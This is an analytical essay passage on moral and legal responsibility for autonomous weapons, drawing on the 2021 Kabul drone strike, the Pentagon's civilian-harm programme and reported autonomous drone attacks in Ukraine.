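A commander can, however, watch for a rise in the rate of wrongful strikes. If the rate were still 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more wrongful strikes in the first 100 engagements would be less than 1 in 5,000. Three such strikes would therefore be good evidence that the test results no longer apply, and a licence could require the army to stop using the munition after the third. This would work only if somebody examined the wreckage to find out whether the targets were tractors.

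The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that it makes little sense to call a weapon reliable without specifying the task and the user. Even a rifle has no single reliability figure, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. An autonomous weapon also depends on the work of technicians, programmers and armourers, which laboratory scores don't reflect.

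Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that the Patriot crew mistook the Tornado for. It usually homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If a commander fires one where both are present, it may destroy the transmitter while behaving as it always does. Wood says the missile is predictable and the commander is negligent. The missile's failure rate could be near zero over the open sea and very high beside an airport.

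On this view, a licence for the munition should name the terrain, the task and the crew's training, much as a drug licence names the disease and the dose. Wood treats this as a reason to avoid sweeping conclusions about autonomous weapons, since skilled users can work around a weapon's limitations. But they can only work around limitations they know about. Even the best crew would not have saved the first farmer with a plated tractor unless it had kept the munition away from farms altogether.

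### Rating risks without good figures

Officials often have to decide before anyone has run thousands of trials. For such cases, Blanchard and colleagues adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They divide risk into four parts. Hazard is the source of danger, such as a munition's warhead or the munition's tendency to misidentify vehicles. Exposure is who and what lies within its reach. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as poverty that keeps them from leaving. Response is whatever reduces the danger, including geofences, remote switches, audits and liability rules. Assessors also look at how the parts interact, for instance when one malfunction sets off several unintended attacks.

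The assessors then place each possible harm on a grid. Their illustrative version has five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide, and rates every combination as negligible, low, high or extreme. The two most severe rows are:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
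| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |

The most useful step corrects for weak evidence. If assessors put the chance of a wrongful strike below 20% but know little about the conditions, they may treat that estimate as equivalent to a well-supported one in the next band up. The munition's desert trials are strong evidence about how it behaves in deserts but weak evidence about farmland. If the harm counts as major, the same estimate would therefore give a low rating in the desert and a high one on farmland.

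The likelihood bands are much too wide for lethal errors. A serious harm is rated negligible whether its likelihood is 15% or 1 in 1,000. The rating also depends on the period assessors choose. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 10% over 100 engagements and 63% over 1,000. A major harm from the same weapon would therefore rate as low for the shorter mission and extreme for the longer one. Blanchard and colleagues offer the grid only as a starting point and mention that critics have proposed continuous scales. A defence ministry that used it would need finer bands and a fixed period.

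A rating does not show whether a risk is worth taking, which depends on what the weapon is for. To compare the two, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. C is how much the military purpose matters in the particular case. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general importance of the principle and the purpose. The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting the principle. Suppose a ministry scores I at 4 and C at 2, and sets Wₓ and Wᵧ equal. The result is 2, which counts against the weapon. If the army is defending its capital and C rises to 8, the result falls to 0.5. Blanchard and colleagues give no scores because any figures would look arbitrary while states disagree so much. They want a forum of governments, armed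 forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Under this method's formula, a great enough military need can justify a weapon that is more dangerous to civilians than soldiers would be, whereas Simpson and Müller's first condition rules out such a weapon however great the need. The farmers would surely prefer Simpson and Müller's rule. But Blanchard and colleagues count the loss of useful weapons as a risk of regulation, since very strict rules might exclude a weapon that would have complied with the law better than the soldiers it replaced.

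### Joint responsibility through roles

A licence can set how much risk is acceptable and still leave open who must answer to a victim's family, which is the main subject of Miller's theory. He holds that people act jointly when each does his own part to achieve a collective end, meaning an end that all of them have, each partly because the others do.

In his example, a soldier reports a man digging by himself, perhaps to bury a bomb. A drone flies over, analysts study the video and conclude that it is a bomb, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The joint responsibility belongs to the individuals, not to the crew as a separate entity. The army's rules may still make the commander alone formally answerable, because institutional responsibility depends on how the institution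 has defined each job.

Miller thinks that a weapon's unpredictability gives nobody an excuse. On this view, politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon might behave unpredictably are responsible if they deploy it and it does unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share that responsibility. Miller's earlier policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), denies that there is a moral responsibility gap but allows that there may be a legal one.

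So far this is close to the "known unknowns" argument that people who know a machine will sometimes fail cannot plead surprise. Miller adds that an institution can create duties that nobody had before. If no one in the army has the job of finding out what local civilian vehicles look like, then when the munition hits a plated tractor, everyone can truthfully say that it was not their job to ask. If the army creates a post for an officer to survey the vehicles in each district before a launch, an officer who skips the survey has neglected a duty, and investigators know where to start. The officer does not need to think of plated tractors in advance, because he would see them during the survey.

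Failures in these jobs can lead to discipline, damages or prosecution. Miller would make punishment depend mostly on how bad the outcome was and partly on each person's contribution, so commanders would usually face harsher punishment than their subordinates. People who failed to stop or report others could also be liable. He would also consider prosecuting a whole unit or institution when many small contributions, none of them normally a crime, together cause a disaster.

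### Which weapons Miller would allow

Miller sorts weapons by what people can do after launch. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until an operator decides that it should. With a human on the loop, it can attack without that decision, but somebody can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it is active. Miller calls only the last kind "autonomous", although human-on-the-loop weapons also select and attack targets without further human action.

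He would prohibit lethal weapons of the last kind. Software can follow a rule such as "fire only at people carrying rifles", but it cannot recognise innocence or weigh a moral reason, so he thinks people must stay in control. Where a weapon with a human in the loop can do the job, armed forces should use that. They may use one with a human on the loop in some battles that move too fast for individual decisions, and he describes three situations:

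- People have enough time and information to judge each target and cancel the attack.
- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but people can stop the whole engagement. A warship might face a squadron of enemy aircraft with no civilians nearby.
- There is a single attacker and no time for an informed judgement. A suicide pilot might be flying a huge bomb towards a city.

Miller treats the second and third situations as moral dilemmas in which the weapon may be justified, depending on what is at stake. The third is a problem for his prohibition because the operator has a switch but cannot sensibly decide whether to press it, which in practice is very close to having no switch. An army could technically comply with the prohibition by adding a switch to a weapon that Miller wants to ban.

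Wood would permit some weapons that the rule excludes. He suggests that an army could send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench without live oversight, if it confined them to the trench and to a short period. Gunners who shell a trench also make no further judgements about those shells after they fire. If only enemy soldiers are in the trench, a switch seems to add little, except that it might allow someone to stop the attack if soldiers try to surrender.

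Miller accepts software that learns, within limits. The unpredictability may be tolerable if the weapon cannot learn during a mission, carries a small warhead, has a short range and operates far from civilians, and if much depends on the result. He would not allow any of these weapons for policing in peacetime. The loitering munition could qualify in an empty stretch of front if it sent video back and waited before striking. If an enemy jammed the link, nobody could override the munition, so it would have to break off its attack.

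### Shared ends and scapegoats

Miller's theory works best for a drone crew in one room. It is harder to apply to an engineer who trained the munition's software and changed jobs two years before the war. She never met the commander and may not have known which country would buy the munition. Even if both wanted it to destroy tanks, neither wanted this because the other did, so they may not have acted jointly by Miller's definition.

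Isaac Taylor, in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, examines several theories of collective responsibility and concludes that they will be "of limited use" in filling the responsibility gap. Either the theory does not fit the way people use AI, or the group is responsible in a sense that does not remove the problems caused by having nobody responsible. One such problem might be that a widow has no particular person to confront. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is more hopeful and offers a collective theory meant to cover cases in which very many people contribute to a failure.

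Miller can answer part of Taylor's criticism. His theory needs no group mind, and an institution can link people who never meet by giving them duties towards one another. If the engineer's contract requires her to list the kinds of vehicle missing from her training data, and the commander's orders require him to read the list, each relies on the other to keep farmers safe. But the link has to exist before the accident, and investigators cannot invent a collective end afterwards.

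In a reply to Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that armed forces rarely need a theory of groups. He says it is almost always obvious which person or few people decided to deploy the weapon, and that they are responsible for the decision and everything that follows from it. This is a helpful correction to talk of machines that go to war by themselves. But Sparrow's imagined case also had a commander who launched the aircraft, and Sparrow still doubted that responsibility for the launch made it fair to blame the commander for a massacre nobody could have predicted. Wood's argument does not resolve that doubt.

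Another worry is that a role can make its holder a scapegoat. A lieutenant may have the title of safety officer without the rank to stop a launch, and an army that writes its own job descriptions may benefit from having such an officer to blame. Miller replies that armed forces must design both the job and the technology so that the holder can exercise moral judgement, and must match punishment to each person's contribution. This is right in principle, but someone outside the unit would have to check that the lieutenant could have stopped the launch in practice.

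Blaming individuals can also leave the larger failure unaddressed. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* uses as an example the scandal in which British patients received infected blood products. Doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes in licensing, procurement, risk assessment and communication. Many of them deserve some blame, but each contribution may have been small, and identifying the individuals at fault would not show what was wrong with the system as a whole. Miller's proposal to prosecute institutions as well as individuals is partly a response to this problem.

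Luciano Floridi, one of Blanchard's co-authors, goes further in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016). He considers harm that arises from many individually harmless actions in a network of people and machines. He would hold everyone who contributed to the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is reason to excuse them. The idea comes partly from strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people pay for harm without proof of fault. If everyone in the network knows the rule, they all have a reason to check on each other. Under this rule a lone lieutenant would not bear all the responsibility, but the mechanic who charged the munition's battery would also be held responsible, so the rule makes more sense as a way to improve a system than as a basis for punishment.

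### When every duty was met

Suppose the army did everything these proposals require. The munition put every known group of civilians at less risk than soldiers would have, and engineers could not have made it safer. The tests included farm vehicles, an officer surveyed the district, and a supervisor watched the video with time to intervene. A farmer then drove out in a tractor he had armoured the night before. On the screen it looked like a small troop carrier, so the supervisor let the attack proceed.

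| | Who is responsible for the death? | Does anybody deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and Müller | Possibly the force that used the munition, as a drug company is for side effects | No |
| Miller | The commanders who chose to deploy it, jointly, and perhaps the supervisor | Not necessarily |
| Wood | Whoever decided to deploy it | Not if the decision was careful |
| Floridi | By default, everyone who contributed | No fault is necessary for responsibility |
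| Taddeo and Blanchard | Nobody, because they forbid the gambit for lethal weapons | The army should not have used the munition |

The first four rows differ less than they seem to. Miller says that being responsible is different from deserving blame, so his commanders could be responsible for the farmer's death without having done anything wrong. His disagreement with Simpson and Müller is mainly about whether particular officers must answer for it. Simpson and Müller seem right that blame would be unfair here, since nobody can name a reasonable precaution that the army failed to take. But Miller's view gives the family more, because they can ask the commanders why they thought the munition was worth the risk. Miller also makes commanders responsible for good outcomes, so they would get credit when the munition did something unexpectedly good.

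The family also needs money, and payment need not wait for a finding of fault. Simpson and Müller point out that the law can require perfection even where morality does not, and that this might prevent many wrongful deaths. Suppose a ministry had to pay £500,000 for every wrongful strike and expected ten of them. If £1 million of extra training data would halve the number, buying it would save the ministry £2.5 million in payments, or £1.5 million after the cost of the data. The same payment would have to apply when soldiers kill the wrong person. Otherwise the ministry could save money by sending soldiers instead of the munition, even where soldiers would wrongly kill more people.

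## The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and accountability inside armed forces

An American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. No autonomous weapon was involved, but the strike is evidence of how armed forces treat their own lethal mistakes. Any scheme for holding someone responsible for an autonomous weapon relies on an armed force to investigate the harm and act on its findings. The Kabul investigation was easier than one involving an autonomous weapon would be, because people made every decision.

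### Eight hours watching one car

On 26 August, during the US evacuation from Kabul airport, an attack at one of the airport's gates killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, said at a press briefing three weeks later that in the 36 hours before the drone strike, his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about threats from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of it conflicted, but a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

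As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. on 29 August. Its occupants collected a bag and drove on. The drones followed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, all day as he picked up passengers, visited offices and carried containers. At about the time men were unloading bags and jugs from his car, the Americans received a report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies.

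Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* gives innocent explanations for what the drones filmed. One item was a laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss, but it matched intelligence about how ISIS-K had attacked the airport. Ahmadi was also filling large bottles with water because the supply at his home was unreliable. The strike cell, a targeting team in Qatar, thought the bottles held explosives.

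At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. The cell feared he could reach the airport within moments and thought hitting a parked car would endanger fewer people. It reported two adult men at the scene. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the car, killed Ahmadi, his cousin, his 20-year-old son and seven children. One of the children was two years old, according to CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns for civilians in war. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports that investigators later found evidence in the video that children were there two minutes before the launch.

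McKenzie insisted that his forces had not rushed the strike, but he also said they had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning what people in a place normally do. Both statements can be true, because the cell had spent eight hours learning about one car but knew too little about how other people in Kabul normally drove.

An invented example shows how much this missing knowledge matters. Suppose that one in every 200 white Corollas that attract attention carries a bomb. Analysts see three signs in one of them: a bag changes hands, men load heavy containers, and the car makes several short stops. A car with a bomb would show each sign 90% of the time. If the analysts assume that an ordinary car shows each sign only 5% of the time, and that the signs are independent, the odds that this car carries a bomb are:

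(1/199) × (0.90/0.05)³ ≈ 29 to 1, or a probability of 97%

But if ordinary cars show each sign half the time, because people in the city share lifts and carry water, the odds are:

(1/199) × (0.90/0.50)³ ≈ 0.03 to 1, or a probability of 3%

To correct the first estimate, somebody would have had to watch cars with no link to ISIS-K, or ask an Afghan colleague what people usually carry in jugs. More video of the same car would not have corrected it. Targeting software trained on the same false assumption would make the same mistake.

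Some of the intelligence was good, which made the error harder to spot. McKenzie said that ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport from the watched compound less than a day after the strike. The political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept (2021) that the recent attack had also prepared everyone to look for another bomber. In 2003, Patriot officers who had extra time used it to test an alarm and held their fire. The strike cell in Kabul had far more time, but used it to collect more signs that seemed to fit what it already believed.

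### The investigations and the decision to punish nobody

About six hours after the strike, US Central Command acknowledged that civilians might have died. Senior officers kept defending the attack, and on 1 September General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called it "righteous". Their evidence included a large fireball, which they took for a second explosion caused by a bomb in the car. Analysts later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

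The military finished its first investigation in less than two weeks but did not release it, according to Common Dreams. On 17 September, after The New York Times had published its own video investigation, McKenzie apologised and said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome."

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a second review, by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Said had 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation. He found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief). He found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing the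 cause as an "aggregate process breakdown", to which many people had contributed. The Pentagon published a short summary and kept the full report classified.

Said did not recommend discipline and left the question to commanders, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. Austin referred the question to McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command. They found no grounds to penalise anyone, even with a reprimand, and Austin approved their recommendation in December 2021. McKenzie had called himself fully responsible in September, yet he helped decide that nobody would face any consequences. He may have been honest in his judgment, but a civilian court would not let someone in his position decide the case.

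The decision can reasonably be defended. The people in the cell believed what they reported, and if each of them made one small error, punishing any one of them severely would have been unfair. Commanders may instead have been lenient with colleagues. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the evidence about who did what is in the classified report.

### Chomanski's first objection: responsibility without consequences

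Chomanski uses the Kabul strike to challenge Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal that people accept responsibility in advance for a weapon's unpredicted behaviour. He imagines Jay, a senior official who accepts responsibility for a non-lethal autonomous weapon that then causes serious unforeseen damage. Taddeo and Blanchard hold that Jay is morally responsible, but they do not explain what should happen to him.

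Chomanski considers two principles that would fill this gap. Under the stronger one, if Jay is morally responsible for the damage, he should also be legally responsible unless there is a very good reason against it. Under the weaker one, he should at least suffer some adverse consequence, perhaps to his career or reputation. Chomanski thinks that if neither happens, an important part of responsibility is missing. The victims see nobody answer for the damage, and the next official has less reason to be careful. Jay may still feel guilty and outsiders may blame him, and Chomanski accepts that this is worth something.

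He doubts that armed forces would satisfy even the weaker principle, because the people who would enforce it have little reason to do so. He quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which called American military justice "commander-driven". The system relied on troops to report possible crimes by their own side. Commanders then decided whether to send a case to trial, even when an investigation might raise questions about their own judgement. Taddeo and Blanchard's eight recommendations include audits and redress, but the armed forces would run them.

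Chomanski expects little outside scrutiny of the armed forces. He draws on the political scientist Richard Hanania to argue that voters and elected officials know little about military affairs, and that only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. He thinks non-lethal damage by autonomous weapons would get even less attention than deaths do, at least once robots in war were no longer new. He concludes that officers would use the weapons too freely.

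Since Amnesty wrote, the law has changed so that independent military lawyers, rather than commanders, decide whether to prosecute murder, manslaughter and several other serious offences committed after 27 December 2023. But an honest mistake like the one Said described would rarely amount to one of these crimes, and commanders still control reprimands and most lesser punishments.

The Kabul strike supports Chomanski's objection, but it is a single case that he chose because it ended this way. The captain of USS Gettysburg lost his command within weeks of shooting down a Navy jet, which satisfies the weaker principle without a trial. He was one identifiable person whose duty was to know the state of his ship, whereas Said described the Kabul strike as a failure spread across many people. An officer who had signed for an autonomous weapon would be as easy to identify as the captain, so accepting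 responsibility in advance would remove one common reason for punishing nobody. The officer's superiors could still excuse him.

### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon responded to the Kabul strike and earlier civilian deaths mainly with a programme to prevent more. In 2022 it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, and in December 2023 it extended civilian-harm rules to the whole department (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). The plan required the department to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and collected data.

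ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* describes how the programme worked inside the regional commands. Specialists tried to build a picture of civilian life around possible targets, and some acted as a "red team" to argue against plans, as Said had proposed after the Kabul strike. A specialist who knew about Kabul's water shortages could have told the strike cell that jugs were a weak sign of a bomb.

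The programme shrank rapidly after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025. He let commanders choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine commands chose the 65% cut and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". It had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but by the start of the war with Iran in February 2026 it had one. Across the department, the number of specialists fell from just under 200 to about two dozen.

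Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre went from 40 people to nine during 2025. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, including an American attack in February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Early reports attributed the attack to outdated intelligence. Checking such information was the kind of work the programme existed to do, but nobody has shown that a full staff would have caught the error.

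A May 2026 report on the programme by the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department had made progress until 2025 and had since been shutting down parts of the plan (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the legal requirement for the programme. Congressman Adam Smith told the Army's leader that it was breaking the law by ending the funding. Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), which will probably let him press the point harder.

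The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, where it would have more influence. But the United States sent no delegation when the allied group on protecting civilians, which it had helped to found, met in September (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

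This history only partly fits Chomanski's account. He expects commanders to resist scrutiny, but most of them defended this programme because they thought it helped them hit the right targets, and a civilian leader cut it. Commanders seem to have more reason to support work that prevents mistakes than to punish the people who make them. The history does support Chomanski's doubt that writing a safeguard into official policy is enough to keep it working, because even a statute did not keep this programme working.

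### His second objection: too much caution

Chomanski also thinks that if armed forces did enforce responsibility, officers might refuse to use weapons that would save lives. He compares them to officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the patients harmed are easy to identify and the agency gets the blame. If it takes two extra years to approve a good drug, people die of the untreated disease and hardly anyone blames the agency. Critics argue that its officials therefore spend too long on each decision.

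His best example comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the approval from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on holiday.

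In Chomanski's military version of the case, Kay has an autonomous weapon that a risk assessment clearly favours using. An ethics audit of the weapon is nearly complete, and by custom nobody uses a weapon during an audit. Kay would be blamed for haste if she deployed it and something went wrong, but nobody would blame her for waiting. She therefore waits, although using the weapon might have saved innocent lives.

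The comparison with drug regulators fits best when the weapon would protect people who have no influence over the officer. Patients can campaign for a drug, but villagers on the enemy's side may never learn that a safer weapon was in storage. The comparison fits less well when the weapon would protect an army's own troops, because soldiers and their commanders will complain about delay. Chomanski acknowledges that armies exist partly to do harm and that officers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators.

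He then turns to Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys in July 1995. United Nations peacekeepers were based nearby but did not stop the killing. Their mandate arguably allowed lethal force only in self-defence. The UN later authorised most missions to use force to protect civilians, but twenty years after the massacre the lawyers Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver found that peacekeepers hardly ever did so. One reason they gave was that peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

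Srebrenica is weaker evidence than the insulin story. Ryngaert and Schrijver also blamed overstretched missions, poor information and governments that gave their own troops separate orders, and Chomanski does not claim that fear of blame was the main cause. Peacekeepers also risk death if they fight, a reason for caution that an officer launching an unmanned weapon does not have. Inaction can also bring blame, as it did in 2019, when the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had not offered the chance to stay in their compound.

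A closer military parallel is the Air Force's 2003 decision to bar Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission, although this left troops exposed to missiles. The officers responsible may have been trying to protect lives rather than avoid blame, but the rule shows that armed forces can become very cautious after a visible mistake.

### An officer who counts only blame

Both objections follow from the same incentives, although one is that officers will be reckless and the other is that they will be timid. An example with invented figures shows how.

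An officer must decide whether to place an autonomous gun beside a town to shoot down attack drones. If she leaves it in storage, enemy drones will kill an average of six civilians a month. If she deploys it, they will kill an average of two, and the gun will kill one by mistake. Deploying it therefore cuts expected civilian deaths from six a month to three.

Suppose she cares only about blame, and loses 10 points for every death the gun causes but none for a death the enemy causes. She would lose 10 points by deploying the gun and none by storing it, so she stores it, and on average three more people die.

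Her superiors also like officers who act, so suppose she gains 2 points for deploying any weapon. The table adds two other guns and varies how often the army enforces the blame.

| Gun | Deaths it causes | Deaths it prevents | Expected blame if enforced for 5% of deaths | Expected blame if always enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town's gun | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 |
| A badly made gun | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 30 |
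| A gun that defends a city | 3 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |

When enforcement is rare, the expected blame is always below 2 points, so she deploys all three guns, including the one that kills more people than it saves. When enforcement is constant, she rejects all three. No rate in between would solve the problem, because the badly made gun, which adds two deaths, always carries the same blame as the city's gun, which prevents 27.

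Blaming her for inaction would distinguish the guns. Suppose that enforcement is constant and she also loses 10 points for each death that a stored gun would have prevented. She now loses 40 points for storing the town's gun and 10 for deploying it. She loses 10 for storing the badly made gun and 30 for deploying it, and 300 for storing the city's gun and 30 for deploying it. With or without the 2 points of credit, she makes the right choice each time, deploying the town's and city's guns and storing the badly made one.

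A real army would struggle to apply this rule because investigators can count the people a gun has killed but can only estimate how many people an unused gun would have saved. The manufacturer would have an interest in a high estimate.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Independent investigators would address the conflict of interest in the Kabul case most directly. They would also need access to classified intelligence, since journalists could show that Ahmadi was an aid worker but could not examine every report the strike cell had read. An inspector general has such access and can criticise his own department, as the 2026 report on the civilian-harm programme shows. But he cannot force the department to change, and he may lose his job, as the Pentagon's previous inspector general did. Just Security reports doubts about the office's political independence under his successor, and the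 former chief of harm assessments at the civilian protection centre told The Intercept (2026) that the office's report was a "whitewash". An investigator whom neither the defence secretary nor the president could dismiss would be more convincing, as would one who could refer cases directly to prosecutors.

No-fault reporting, by contrast, is meant to find dangers before they kill anyone. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. The Army failed in much the same way when it did not pass on information about the false missile tracks in Jordan before the Patriot accidents.

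Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Denmark provides unusually clear evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. Its air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law protected them, and 980 in the year after. Reports can alert authorities to dangers they would otherwise not know to correct, but the increase does not prove that the law prevented crashes, because aviation has become safer for many reasons.

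Armed forces could treat a strike that a crew called off at the last moment as a near miss. If another cell had once nearly attacked a car because of its water jugs, a report might have warned the cell that followed Ahmadi. For an autonomous weapon, software could log every time a supervisor cancelled an attack. The US Air Force already protects what witnesses say in its safety investigations of crashes, and runs a separate inquiry for other purposes. Secrecy would limit how widely units could share strike reports. The protection should stop at near misses, as it does in civil aviation, so that a commander could not escape discipline for killing a family by reporting it promptly.

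Requiring officials to record their reasons for not deploying a weapon would make inaction easier to criticise. The Pentagon began to do this for counter-drone weapons with Hegseth's memo of September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and each obstacle must have a named owner and a deadline. If an approver does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It is too early to know whether the rule has saved any lives.

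An approver facing a 30-day limit may say yes because it is easier than writing a refusal. Deadlines may have had a similar effect on drug reviews. After Congress gave the FDA deadlines in 1992, reviews became much faster, but Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed this finding. Requiring the same signed estimate for either decision, of the deaths expected with the weapon and without it, would make approval no easier than refusal. Investigators could also compare the estimate with what happened, whether the officer used the weapon or left it in storage.

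## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

Investigators of the Kabul strike could interview the people who had picked the car, but in two attacks in Ukraine, software reportedly made the final choice of target. A drone manufacturer says that ten Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, and Ukrainian officials say that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia attack is much better, though most of it comes from one side in the war.

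### Near Bakhmut, 2024

The Bakhmut test became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* identifies him as a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he described ten quadcopters that flew to the front line in a setting called Terminator Mode. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

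The story seems to rest almost entirely on Kokhanovskyy's word. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified it with "if confirmed". Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so a story about how deadly they are may help him sell them. But it would be an awkward story to invent, because Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If the rule already applied in 2024, either the test broke it or somebody granted an exception. The piloted drones arrived later, so what they observed is weak evidence of what killed the soldiers, since artillery and ordinary drones kill people on that front every day.

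Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024, but it is unclear whether Fedorov said this too.

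The test may not have been the first of its kind either. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that Turkish drones capable of attacking without a data link had been used against retreating forces in Libya. The experts did not establish whether the drones were acting autonomously at the time or whether they killed anyone.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since the morning, the head of the regional administration said that day (UNN, *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие*, 2026). In the afternoon a drone killed two people at one station and injured nine, according to his first count (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead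 as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that the drone had been choosing its own final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises that investigation. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft, and it flew in a group of about six. None of them transmitted radio signals or had antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found a Jetson Orin inside the drone, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that listed what it should attack.

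Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was to choose the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The deaths may therefore have had little to do with how the drone chose its target. A drone on a simple autopilot could have flown into the same wall. The attack was foreseeably dangerous to civilians even without the unexpected crash, because the drone was meant to blow up propane tanks at a city petrol station in the afternoon. Had it done so, it might have killed more people.

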